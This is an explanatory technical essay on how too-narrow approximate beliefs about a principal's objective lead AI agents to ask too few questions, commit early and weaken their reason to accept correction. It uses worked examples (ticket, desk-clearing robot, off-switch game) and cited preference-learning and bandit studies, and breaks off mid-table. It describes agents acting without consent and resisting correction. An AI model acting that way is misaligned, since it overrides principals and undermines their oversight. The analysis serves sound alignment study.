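# How overconfident approximate beliefs about objectives make AI agents ask too little, commit too early and resist correction

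## Agents that act on a belief about what someone wants

An AI agent rarely gets a complete statement of what the person it works for wants. The request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the hour, the number of guests and the restaurant's name. Some agents are designed to treat the objective of their principal (the person or group they work for) as uncertain. An objective here is a reward or utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible objectives and revises it as evidence comes in. It uses the distribution to decide whether to act, ask a question or defer, which means proposing an action and letting the principal allow or stop it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an assistance game, a cooperative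 game in which the human and the agent share one reward but only the human knows the intent it depends on.

Agents can rarely compute the exact distribution over what someone wants, so in practice they use approximations, and several common ones are too narrow. An agent with too narrow a belief expects to learn little from asking a question and to gain little from a person's veto. It therefore asks less than it should, commits too early and has a weaker reason to accept correction.

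Frontier agents ask too little, but it is unclear why. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven of them 130 incompletely specified phone tasks, a log of 3,051 past events from the user's life, and a simulated user who would answer questions. The agents could find some of the missing details in the log and could get the rest only by asking. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got only 47.7% of the tasks fully right, and it elicited about 44% of the details that only the user could supply. Gemini 3.7 Flash elicited 10.6%. Adding an explicit clarification phase raised the share of details elicited but also led to more needless questions. The benchmark measures behaviour, not belief, so an agent might skip a question because it is too sure of what the user wants, because it is reluctant to take up the user's time, or because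 its training never rewarded asking.

### One answer, one update

Suppose the principal is planning a trip, and the agent thinks they mostly want either to save money (thrift) or to arrive soon (hurry). Based on earlier trips, the agent gives thrift a probability of 0.4 and hurry 0.6. It asks whether the principal would rather take a slow, cheap train or a fast, expensive flight.

To learn from the reply, the agent needs a response model, which gives the probability of each answer under each objective. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, use a logistic one among others:

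P(train | objective) = e^(u(train)/τ) / (e^(u(train)/τ) + e^(u(flight)/τ))

Here u is the utility of each option under the objective in question, and τ sets how noisy the answers are. Say that thrift puts the train about 1.4 units above the flight, that hurry puts the flight 1.4 units above the train, and that τ is 1. A thrifty principal then picks the train with probability 0.8 and a hurried one with probability 0.2. The principal answers "train". Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of that answer and rescales:

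thrift: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
hurry: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
P(thrift | train) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

A second answer of the same kind, independent of the first once the objective is given, would bring thrift to about 0.91.

The split of 0.73 to 0.27 is the exact posterior, which Bayes' rule gives from this prior, this response model and this one answer. An approximate posterior is any computable substitute for it. The approximation is overconfident if it is narrower than the exact posterior or leaves out objectives to which the exact posterior gives non-negligible probability. For example, an agent that ruled out hurry after hearing "train" once would be overconfident.

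### Why the exact posterior is usually out of reach

With two objectives the whole computation is two products and a division. A realistic objective is a function over every state the agent might bring about, and there the cost explodes. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote down the posterior over reward functions R for an agent that watches an expert at work:

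P(R | O) = (1/Z′) · exp(α · Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) · P(R)

O is the list of situations sᵢ and the actions aᵢ that the expert took in them. Q* is the total reward the expert can expect from taking action aᵢ in situation sᵢ and behaving optimally afterwards, if R is the true reward. α is how confident the agent is in the expert's ability to pick good actions.

Z′ is a sum over every possible reward function, and Ramachandran and Amir call it hard to compute. Each value of Q* also takes a lot of computation, because it means solving a planning problem from scratch for that candidate reward. They avoided computing Z′ by using a random walk through the space of rewards, which needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points, and they reduced the planning by starting from the policy found at the previous point. This worked for their test problems of 10 to 1,000 states. The shape of the posterior is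 also awkward. They note that such posteriors are typically multimodal, with several separate peaks, and in their small illustration three quite different reward functions explain the same behaviour.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is harder to scale than the early results suggest. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) lists three obstacles: older methods treat the reward as a linear combination of hand-made features, assume a finite set of states, and re-solve the planning problem for every sampled reward. Where planning means training a deep network, one solve can take hours, and the method needs thousands. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) notes the same bottleneck and avoids it by using preferences between demonstrations, because comparing two finished trajectories takes no planning. Even so, *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati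 and Sadigh, 2021), a robotics library for learning from such comparisons, keeps the reward linear to stay tractable and represents the posterior by samples.

When the agent represents wants in ordinary language, nobody can list the candidate wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that a language model's probabilities are a poor substitute for a prior and a response model, since they often change with typos and text length.

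Four kinds of approximation matter for what follows.

- Variational inference picks, from a simple family such as bell curves, the distribution q closest to the exact posterior p, usually by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence E_q[log(q/p)]. That average runs over q only, so missing a peak of p costs little, and *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) accordingly calls the method mode-seeking: it tends to fit one peak and miss the others.
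- An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. If the models share a starting point or a blind spot, they can agree where the evidence has settled nothing, and the ensemble has then collapsed.
- A particle method keeps a finite weighted list of candidate objectives and shifts weight among them as evidence arrives. Reweighting cannot give any probability to an objective that is missing from the list, unless the method also proposes new candidates.
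- Amortized inference trains a network in advance to turn evidence directly into an approximate posterior, so that no fresh computation is necessary for each new principal. Its output can only be as good as the match between the training cases and the case at hand.

Real systems mix these methods. Chan and van der Schaar's method is both variational and amortized, with one network that takes in a state and outputs a mean and variance for its reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use particles (five in their question-answering tests) and have a language model propose the candidates and score how well each fits the conversation.

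### What a question is worth

Let U be the utility to the principal of some action the agent is considering, with a safe default (do nothing, say) worth 0. If the agent must decide now, it acts when the mean of U is positive and otherwise takes the default, which is worth max(E[U], 0). If it can first hear what U is, it acts only in the cases where U is positive, and by its present belief that is worth E[max(U, 0)]. With c for the cost of the question, the value of asking is

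E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) − c

Suppose an agent can buy a non-refundable ticket that it believes is worth +10 to the principal with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. The expected value of buying is 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, so the agent buys if it doesn't ask. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it buys only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Asking therefore adds 4.5 by avoiding the 30% chance of losing 15. If the interruption is worth −1 to the principal, the net gain from asking is 3.5, so the agent should ask.

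Most answers reveal less than the exact value of U. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Value of Information*. For each possible answer, the agent updates its belief and finds the value of the best action under it. It averages these values over the answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking. The agent asks the question with the highest positive result, and acts if none is positive. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) restates the well-known result that perfect information never has negative value to a decision maker before the cost of asking is subtracted. Intuitively, the agent could always ignore what it hears. But the value of an answer can easily be zero. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has no positive value if it doesn't change the belief, what the agent has permission to do, or the values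 of its later actions. Vendrov and colleagues prefer value of information to plain information gain because often only a small part of what an agent could learn bears on its decision.

The calculation helps even with a rough belief. On simulated household tasks with hidden user preferences, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' particle agent satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. General reasoning agents without an explicit belief tended to ask less as their reasoning effort went up. Dong and colleagues' agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. But agents can also overestimate the value of asking. When Dong and colleagues varied the penalty per question in a guessing game, their agent scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, where asking nothing would have scored 0. The approximations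 above deserve suspicion because so many of them lead agents to ask too little.

### When uncertainty about the objective matters

An agent that is unsure of the objective will not, in general, act more carefully than one that is sure. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent planning in a known environment can ignore its uncertainty about the reward, because it would behave in exactly the same way if it replaced the whole distribution over reward functions with their average.

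The policy that is best for the mean reward is also best under the whole belief, however wide the belief is. Ramachandran and Amir prove this using the linearity of expected total reward. A policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state, determines how much time the agent can expect to spend in each state. Its expected total reward is the sum, over all states, of that time multiplied by the state's reward. This sum can be written as w · R, where w depends only on the policy. Averaging over the belief about R gives E[w · R] = w · E[R], so a policy's expected total reward under the belief depends only on the mean reward.

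The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports an objection from Choi and Kim that optimizing for the mean reward can produce behaviour inconsistent with what the expert did. This is a problem for someone who wants to reconstruct the expert's reward, but it doesn't refute the proof, which concerns only what maximizes expected reward under the belief. A more serious limit is that the proof assumes an agent that maximizes average reward. Chan and van der Schaar mention work on risk-averse agents, which use a distribution over rewards to bound bad outcomes. For these agents, the spread of that distribution matters even when there is nobody to ask.

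An ordinary expected-utility maximizer can replace its belief about the reward with the mean only if it has no way to learn more about the reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress. Once it can ask, its later action can depend on the answer, so the value to compute is E[max(U, 0)] rather than max(E[U], 0), where U is the utility of acting and 0 is the utility of not acting. The two differ only if the agent believes U could be either positive or negative. Deferring to a principal who knows U and allows the action only when U is positive also yields E[max(U, 0)], which is how the off-switch game can treat a switch-off as information about the objective. Likewise, trying an action to find out how good it is helps only if the agent is uncertain about its value.

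In the ticket example, an agent could hold a narrower belief with the same mean of 2.5, expecting +4 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. With nobody to ask, this agent and the one with the wide belief both buy the ticket, so a test that scores only purchases would give them the same result. Now suppose both can ask first, which reduces utility by 1. Before subtracting that 1, asking raises expected utility by 4.5 under the wide belief but only 0.3 under the narrow one, so the narrow agent buys without asking. If the wide belief was the exact posterior, the narrow agent loses 3.5 units of expected utility on that decision.

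### Wrong spread, wrong mean, wrong model

The squeezed belief has the right mean but too little spread. A belief can also have the wrong mean without being too narrow. Suppose the exact posterior is still 0.7 to 0.3, but the agent believes the good and bad outcomes are equally likely. Its mean is then −2.5, so with nobody to ask it wrongly leaves the ticket alone, and the mistake is immediately visible in its behavior. When it can ask, it values a question at 5 before costs, slightly more than it would under the correct belief, so it asks and the answer corrects the mistake. Dropping one peak of a two-peaked posterior usually produces both errors. An agent that kept only the +10 outcome would have too high a mean and no reason to ask.

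Mean-field variational inference, which treats the parameters of the objective as independent of one another, can estimate their mean well but understate their variance. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) proves that with enough data its estimate of the mean is nearly exact. For a Gaussian posterior with covariance matrix Σ, *Beyond prediction* (2015) gives the approximation's variance for parameter k as 1/(Σ⁻¹)ₖₖ. This is never larger than the true variance Σₖₖ, and it is smaller whenever the parameter is correlated with others.

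Whether an agent should ask depends on the spread of U for the action at hand, and an approximation that is too narrow over the parameters can still make that spread too wide. Suppose the objective has one weight for comfort and one for speed, and the evidence shows roughly what their sum is but not how it divides, so that each weight has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9. Mean-field inference gives each weight a variance of 0.19. For an action whose utility depends on comfort minus speed, the approximate variance is 0.38, a tenth of the exact value of 3.8. For an action whose utility depends on comfort plus speed, the approximate variance is also 0.38, but this is nearly double the exact value of 0.2. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove the general version for linear regression, where the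 overestimates occur where the training data concentrate. An agent that relies on this approximation could therefore ask needless questions about familiar choices and skip important ones about unfamiliar choices.

An agent can also be too sure even when its posterior is exact, if its model of the human is wrong. In the train example, the agent assumed a noise level of τ = 1. If the principal in fact answers more erratically, with τ = 2, a thrifty principal picks the train with probability 0.67 and a hurried one with probability 0.33, and the same answer justifies a probability of only 0.57 that the principal is thrifty. The agent still computes 0.73, which is the exact posterior under its wrong model. More computation or a richer family of distributions would bring an overconfident approximation closer to the exact posterior, but would not correct this agent's error.

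The two faults can look identical from outside. Dong and colleagues found that the probabilities their language models stated were reasonably calibrated for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis. A calibration check like this cannot distinguish the faults, because the stated probabilities come with no explicit prior or response model from which to compute an exact posterior. Separating the faults requires a problem small enough to solve exactly. Researchers can then compute the exact and approximate posteriors from the same prior, response model and answers, and apply the same decision rule to both, so any difference in behaviour comes from the approximation.

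## Preference queries when the approximation keeps only one of two objectives

A robot that learns from comparisons shows a person two options, asks which is better, and updates its belief about the reward. Each answer gives it little information and each question takes the person's time, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask another. One published rule estimates how much better the robot would act after hearing the answer. Another estimates how many bits of information the answer would provide about the reward. The robot computes both estimates from its current belief, so if an approximation has dropped one of two objectives from that belief, the robot can conclude under either rule that no question is worth asking.

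### Asking when the answer could improve the next action

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) let a robot ask questions during a task. In one example, a car is stuck behind a slower one and cannot move further left. An aggressive passenger would probably want it to overtake on the right, and a cautious passenger would want it to slow down.

Before deployment, the car trains on many sampled tasks, where each task ω is a different set of preferences about lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. Training gives a function Q(s, a; ω), the total reward the car can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then drives well by the standards of ω. On the road the car does not know ω, and at every step it follows this procedure.

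1. It computes a posterior over the sampled tasks. It starts from the known prior, or from equal probabilities if it has none, and multiplies each task's probability by the probability of every answer so far. The answers follow the logistic response model of the train example, with Q as the utility and β in place of 1/τ, so a higher β means more reliable answers.
2. For each pair of actions a₁ and a₂ that it could ask about, it works out what its posterior would be after either answer.
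3. It finds the best action under each of these two imagined posteriors and compares the result with acting now:

   value of asking = P(a₁) · max E[Q | answer a₁] + P(a₂) · max E[Q | answer a₂] − max E[Q]

Each maximum is over the car's possible actions, and each E averages over tasks.
4. If the highest value exceeds a threshold c, the car asks that question. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected Q.

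The order of "max" and "E" matters. The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum separately for each task and then averages. Because the average of the updated beliefs is the present belief, the terms cancel and every question would have a value of zero. The paper's text instead describes the gain in expected Q of the action the robot takes, which is the version above and presumably the one used in the experiments.

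Myers and colleagues point out two opposing errors in the rule. Averaging Q across tasks assumes that the car will know the right task from the next step on, which overestimates how well it will do. The rule also assumes that the car will never ask again, which leads to an underestimate. Myers and colleagues argue that the errors may offset each other, since the first tends to be large where a later question would be valuable, but they leave the theoretical analysis to future work. Even an agent with a perfect posterior could therefore misjudge when to ask.

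They compared the rule with one that asked at random moments and one that asked when the variance of the best action's Q was high. In the driving simulator, the car reasoned with 100 trained tasks. The simulated passengers came from a separate set of 487, so their exact preferences were not on the car's list. The researchers set the thresholds so that all three methods would ask similar numbers of questions. The value-of-asking rule scored best and asked the fewest questions.

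They then repeated the test with 22 people, each of whom took five drives per method. The table gives the averages.

| Rule | Questions | Immediate repeats of a question | Gap from preferred speed | "Asked at the important decision points" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of asking | 8.2 | 0.0 | 7.9% | 5.3 |
| High variance | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.0 |
| Random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.2 |

The speed figures cover only people who cared more about speed than about their lane. The variance rule mostly repeated the same questions, since a question can leave the variance high without helping to decide what to do next. It did even worse than asking at random in a set of grid mazes with a hidden goal.

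All three rules used the same kind of posterior, a finite list of tasks reweighted by Bayes' rule, so the experiments show that the choice of rule matters but don't test what happens when the posterior is too narrow. Myers and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold c to produce the desired number of questions, which would also make such a fault hard to notice. If a belief understated the value of every question by half, halving c would restore the right behaviour. But if it gave every question a value of zero, no positive c would make the agent ask.

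### Stopping when a question costs more than it tells

The second rule measures a question by what it reveals about the reward, whether or not this changes any action. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, model the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and the robot has to learn the weights ω. The information gain of a question is

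I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | ω)]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure a person with known weights would be about their answer, averaged over the robot's belief about the weights. The difference is the unpredictability that comes from the robot not knowing what the person wants.

Subtracting the second term also makes the questions easier to answer. An older method, volume removal, selects questions whose answers are hard to predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. Information gain gives that question a score of zero. In their user studies, with 15 people in two simulators and 12 with a physical robot arm, participants found the information-gain questions easier to answer.

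Each question also has a cost c, which could be the time it takes to answer. The robot asks the question with the highest I − c and stops when even that is negative. This stopping rule is optimal. Suppose c exceeds I for every question. Because answers overlap in what they reveal, a series of questions can't yield more information than the sum of what each would yield if asked first. That sum is less than the total cost of the questions, so no series is worth asking either. Conversely, if I is at least c for some question, asking it does no harm on average.

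"Optimal" here refers to total information minus total cost, with information calculated from the robot's belief. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 simulated random users to set the cost and another 100 to test the rule in four environments (a linear dynamical system, driving, tossing an object and reaching with a robot arm). In all four, the robot stopped at close to the best achievable total. That is good evidence that the greedy rule works as the theorem predicts. But the score uses the same belief as the rule, so a robot whose belief was too narrow could stop far too early and still score well.

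These experiments represented the posterior with samples from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits each set of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. With enough samples, this approximation approaches the exact posterior, so the main tests of the two stopping rules did not use a one-peak fit.

The same study does include one case of a confident but wrong belief. The robot could learn from human demonstrations before asking questions, and one demonstration sped up learning in all three environments. In the arm-reaching task, though, three demonstrations did worse than one. Good demonstrations are hard to give in that task, and Bıyık and colleagues explain that the extra poor ones concentrated the starting belief further from the true reward. Better sampling would not have fixed this, because the error came from the demonstrations and the model of them.

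### Fitting one bell curve to two peaks

Suppose a household robot could clear its owner's desk. If the owner wants a tidy desk, clearing it is worth +1. If the owner has laid the papers out on purpose, it is worth −4. Leaving the desk alone is worth 0. The exact posterior gives tidiness a probability of 0.7 and the deliberate layout 0.3. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

Clearing the desk has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, so a robot that can't ask should leave it alone. By the same reasoning as in the ticket example, a truthful answer is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 before costs.

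Now suppose the robot can't store this posterior p and has to replace it with a single Gaussian q, a bell curve with one mean and one variance. A continuous curve cannot be compared sensibly with two isolated points, so give each of the two values a little width, say a standard deviation of 0.1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one distribution stands in for another, and it depends on which of them does the averaging:

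KL(p, q) = E_p[log(p/q)]
KL(q, p) = E_q[log(q/p)]

In the first, p does the averaging. If p has a peak where q has almost no probability, log(p/q) is huge there and the average includes it. A good q must then cover everything p covers, so people call this direction mass-covering. For a Gaussian the solution is simple. The part of KL(p, q) that depends on q is

½ log(2πσ²) + E_p[(U − m)²] / (2σ²)

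where m and σ² are the mean and variance of q, and U is the value of clearing the desk. This is smallest when m and σ² equal the mean and variance of p. The mean is −0.5. The variance is 0.7 × 1² + 0.3 × 4² − 0.5² = 5.25, and the standard deviation is about 2.29. (The added width changes these figures only slightly.)

The second averages over q, so it is large when q puts probability where p has hardly any. A wide Gaussian centred on −0.5 therefore has a high divergence, since much of its probability lies in the empty stretch between −4 and +1. A narrow Gaussian on the peak at +1 avoids this. Wherever it has appreciable probability, p is 0.7 times q, so the divergence is about log(1/0.7), or 0.36. The missing peak at −4 adds nothing, because q has practically no probability there. Variational inference is mode-seeking because it minimises this divergence.

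The next table shows what each belief leads to if a question carries a penalty of 0.1. The last column scores the robot's choice under the exact posterior.

| Belief | KL(q, p) | KL(p, q) | Mean value of clearing | Value of asking, before cost | Choice | True expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.70 | ask | 0.60 |
| Gaussian with matched mean and variance | about 120 | 2.5 | −0.50 | 0.69 | ask | 0.60 |
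| Narrow Gaussian at +1 | 0.36 | about 370 | +1.00 | about 0 | clear the desk | −0.50 |
| Narrow Gaussian at −4 | 1.20 | about 870 | −4.00 | about 0 | leave it alone | 0.00 |

The 0.69 comes from the standard formula for a Gaussian, E[max(U, 0)] = mΦ(m/σ) + σφ(m/σ), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. With m = −0.5 and σ = 2.29, the two terms are about −0.207 and 0.893.

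The fit at +1 is much the best of the three Gaussians by the measure the fitting procedure minimizes, but it produces the worst decision. The robot clears the desk without asking and ends up 1.1 below what it would have achieved with the exact posterior. If the fitting algorithm starts near the peak at −4, it can settle there and never find the better fit. The robot would then leave the desk alone and end up 0.6 below the exact posterior's result, so the harm depends partly on where the algorithm starts.

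The divergence does not depend on the stakes. If clearing the papers were worth −40 instead of −4, the fit at +1 would still have a divergence of 0.36, but the true expected value of acting on it would fall to 0.7 − 12 = −11.3. When two peaks are well separated, the divergence from keeping the larger one is at most log 2, or about 0.69, however bad the outcome at the other. An agent that keeps making decisions from such a fit may lose value at every step, so some methods fit the approximation to the decision instead.

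Mass-covering fits lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose clearing the desk is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and +6 with probability 0.1. Both values are positive, so no answer could change the decision and asking is worth nothing. The matched Gaussian has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5. It gives a sizeable probability to negative values that the exact posterior rules out, so asking appears to be worth about 0.125. If asking reduces the reward by 0.1, the robot would still ask. It would lose only that 0.1, whereas the robot with the mode-seeking fit lost 1.1.

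The failure happens only when q is restricted to one peak and p's peaks are far apart relative to their width. If p's peaks overlapped heavily, the best Gaussian under either divergence would spread over both. If q could have two peaks, it could match p exactly, and both divergences would be zero.

### Why information gain fails in the same way

Information gain doesn't depend on the robot's actions, but in the desk example it still gives the robot no reason to keep asking once the value of asking has fallen to zero. Suppose the robot asks whether the owner would rather have the desk cleared or left alone, and the answer follows the logistic model with β = 1. An owner who wants the desk tidy says "clear it" with probability 0.73, and one who has laid out the papers says it with probability 0.02.

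Under the exact posterior, the chance of hearing "clear it" is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.52, so the robot can hardly predict the answer and H(answer) is about 1 bit. The owner's own unpredictability accounts for about 0.63 bits on average, so the question yields about 0.37 bits of information. If the penalty for asking is equivalent to 0.1 bits, the robot asks under the stopping rule. The question also increases expected reward by about 0.49, which is less than 0.70 because the answer may be wrong.

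The robot with the fit at +1 expects to hear "clear it" with probability 0.73, so H(answer) is 0.84 bits. It attributes all of that uncertainty to the owner's noisiness, because every objective it still considers predicts the same 0.73. The second term is therefore also 0.84 bits, and the information gain is about 0.001 bits. The stopping rule ends the conversation before the first question, and the theorem still supports stopping there because its proof takes the belief as given.

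The result is no better if the owner says "leave it alone" without being asked. The exact posterior probability of tidiness would fall from 0.7 to 0.39, and the mean value of clearing would drop to about −2. If the robot with the Gaussian approximation refits it to all the evidence from scratch, it may jump to the peak at −4. If it instead uses its current Gaussian as the new prior, the mean moves only from 1 to about 0.993. It would then take roughly 200 such answers in a row to bring the mean down to zero, because a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the robot update as if it already had strong evidence.

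A rule based only on how unpredictable the answer is would still ask, since 0.84 bits is a lot, but only by accident, and the rule is unreliable. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how such a rule can fail when a robot requests demonstrations. Their grid world has a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert's choice is always unpredictable. An earlier method that seeks out unpredictable choices can therefore request demonstrations from the jail forever and learn nothing.

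The exact posterior in Bıyık and colleagues' own setup has only one peak, so their robot would not have lost one in this way. Their rewards are linear in the weights and the answers are logistic, which makes the logarithm of each answer's probability a concave function of the weights. Their prior is uniform over a ball, so the log posterior is a sum of concave functions and is therefore concave too. A posterior could have two peaks if the prior mixed two kinds of owner, if the answers came from several people who disagree, or if the reward model were nonlinear. Zhou and Biyik note that posteriors over the parameters of a neural network can have many peaks.

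That limits where the desk example applies, since a lot of preference learning in robotics uses linear rewards. But an approximation that keeps the posterior's only peak can still be too narrow. If the posterior has a long tail on one side, a symmetrical bell curve will put some of the probability in the wrong place.

### What experiments have measured

No published comparison was found of how many questions a robot asks under a variational reward posterior and under an exact one. The desk example therefore illustrates a mechanism, but how often it operates in practice is unknown. The nearest evidence is a remark in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses sampling to represent the posterior when choosing which situations a human should demonstrate. The paper reports that variational inference was also tried, but that its uncertainty estimates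 were unreliable for active learning. It gives no figures for this, so the remark doesn't establish that the estimates were too narrow, and demonstrations are a different kind of query from comparisons.

A popular approach to preference learning models the unknown utility with a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions. Pairwise answers make the exact posterior skewed and hard to compute, so the usual substitute is the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the posterior's highest point with its spread set by the curvature there. Like a mode-seeking fit, it describes the posterior only near one peak. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) tests the approximation against the exact posterior after seven random comparisons, with the same prior and settings for both. At one example point, Laplace heavily underestimated both the mean and the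 range of plausible values.

*A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) reports a companion comparison using 45 preferences among 25 points. It covers both Laplace and expectation propagation, which approximates each answer's contribution in turn and is usually more accurate than Laplace but slower. Neither matched the exact posterior well, because both approximations are symmetrical and the exact posterior was strongly skewed. These comparisons vary only the approximation, but they don't measure its effect on behaviour. An approximation that misses a tail lowers the value of asking only if the outcomes in that tail would change the decision.

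Recent papers still use the Laplace approximation. *DT-PBO* (2025) uses it to learn preferences with decision trees and leaves other approximations to future work, and *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses it for its Gaussian-process model.

The most extensive comparison of approximations for choosing preference questions is by Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They trained neural-network reward models on 12 simulated control tasks with five ways of representing uncertainty:

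- an ensemble of five networks
- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network
- a Laplace approximation
- sampling over the network's last layer only
- their own method, which keeps a single Gaussian over a 200-dimensional slice of the parameters and updates it after each answer

Each robot began with 8 answered comparisons and then asked 60 more, chosen by information gain in one version and at random in the other. Zhou and Biyik repeated every run with 12 random seeds and scored how well the model predicted held-out preferences throughout learning. If a posterior is useful for choosing questions, information gain should beat random choice.

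| Posterior | Gain from choosing questions over random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Subspace Gaussian | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

With dropout, the questions the robot chose worked about as well as random ones. This fits earlier findings, which Zhou and Biyik cite, that dropout approximates posteriors poorly. But ranking the methods by how much they gain from choosing questions does not rank them by the quality of their posteriors. The subspace Gaussian gained almost nothing from choosing its questions, yet it predicted preferences better overall than the ensemble, dropout or Laplace, and about as well as last-layer sampling. It did well even with random questions, so choosing them could improve its predictions less.

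The experiment also can't show the failure in the desk example, because every robot had to ask all 60 questions. Under a stopping rule, a robot whose posterior implied little value in any question would have ended the session early. With a fixed number of questions, the same robot only chooses them badly, and it still learns something from the answers to random questions. Measuring how many questions an approximation suppresses would require running each posterior with the same stopping rule and the same penalty per question.

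Zhou and Biyik acknowledge the limits of an approximation with a single peak. They designed their method mainly for one annotator, and when they used labels from many people with differing preferences, none of the five methods predicted the answers well. They suggest particle filters for this case but warn that these may be less efficient. Speed is a large part of the Gaussian's appeal. Their active-learning runs took about 12 minutes with it, compared with 355 minutes for Laplace and 780 for last-layer sampling.

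## Thompson sampling with a posterior that is too narrow

An agent can also learn what someone wants by acting and seeing how they react. A travel assistant that books a guesthouse and gets a lukewarm review has learned something about guesthouses, but nothing directly about the hotels it didn't book. Because the assistant's belief guides what it books, it also affects which evidence the assistant gets next. If the belief is too narrow, the assistant may never collect the evidence that would correct it.

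*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) works out when this happens. Its theorems and experiments concern bandit problems, not agents that serve a principal. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees a noisy reward from it. Each arm has a fixed mean reward that the agent doesn't know. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always picking the best arm. If regret is linear, the average loss per step doesn't shrink towards zero, but if it is sublinear, it does.

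The agents use Thompson sampling. At each step, they draw one hypothesis from the posterior and pick the arm that is best under that hypothesis. The probability of picking an arm therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best one.

The results carry over to an agent learning a principal's objective only under certain conditions:

- The reward has to reflect how much the principal values the action, with noise that the agent models correctly.
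- The principal has to react only to what the agent did. If they say "try a hotel next time", they supply evidence about an untried option.
- The objective has to stay the same, and every action has to remain available after each trial.
- The agent's belief has to decide which actions it tries, through Thompson sampling or something similar.

The condition about reactions is probably the least realistic, since people often volunteer what they would have preferred. It is more realistic when people give only a rating or a click.

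### Measuring the error

Phan and colleagues don't study one particular approximation. They assume only that the approximate posterior Q stays within a distance ε of the exact posterior Π at every step, and they measure the distance by the α-divergence:

D_α(Π, Q) = (1 − ∫ π^α · q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

π and q are the densities of Π and Q, and α determines which kinds of error count most. The formula approaches KL(Q, Π), the mode-seeking divergence that variational inference minimizes, as α approaches 0, and the mass-covering KL(Π, Q) as α approaches 1. The next table shows how the measure treats two opposite errors.

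| Error | α ≤ 0 | 0 < α < 1 | α ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q leaves out a region that Π includes | finite | finite | infinite |
| Q keeps a fixed weight on a region that Π has almost ruled out | grows without limit | finite | finite |

A bound on the divergence rules out an error only where the table shows that the divergence is infinite or grows without limit. For α between 0 and 1, the bound rules out neither error.

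### Two arms and a misleading prior

In the paper's opening example, arm 1 has a true mean of 0.6 and arm 2 a true mean of 0.5, and rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior ranks the arms in the wrong order, with a mean of 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. Phan and colleagues compare exact Thompson sampling with two distorted versions. Both keep the posterior's mean, but one multiplies the covariance by 0.3² and the other by 4.5².

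If two Gaussians Q and Π in two dimensions have the same mean and Q's covariance is s² times Π's, then KL(Q, Π) = s² − 1 − ln s². For the narrow version, s² = 0.09 and the divergence is 0.09 − 1 + 2.41 = 1.50, which matches the paper's 1.5. For the wide version, s² = 20.25 and the paper uses the opposite direction, KL(Π, Q), which is 1/20.25 − 1 + 3.01 ≈ 2.06. The paper gives this as 2.

The distortion matters because it changes how often the agent tries arm 1. The chances below follow from the prior.

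| Belief | Chance of trying arm 1 at the first step | Chance once the agent knows arm 2 is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 13% | 21% |
| Narrow (0.3²) | 0.008% | 0.4% |
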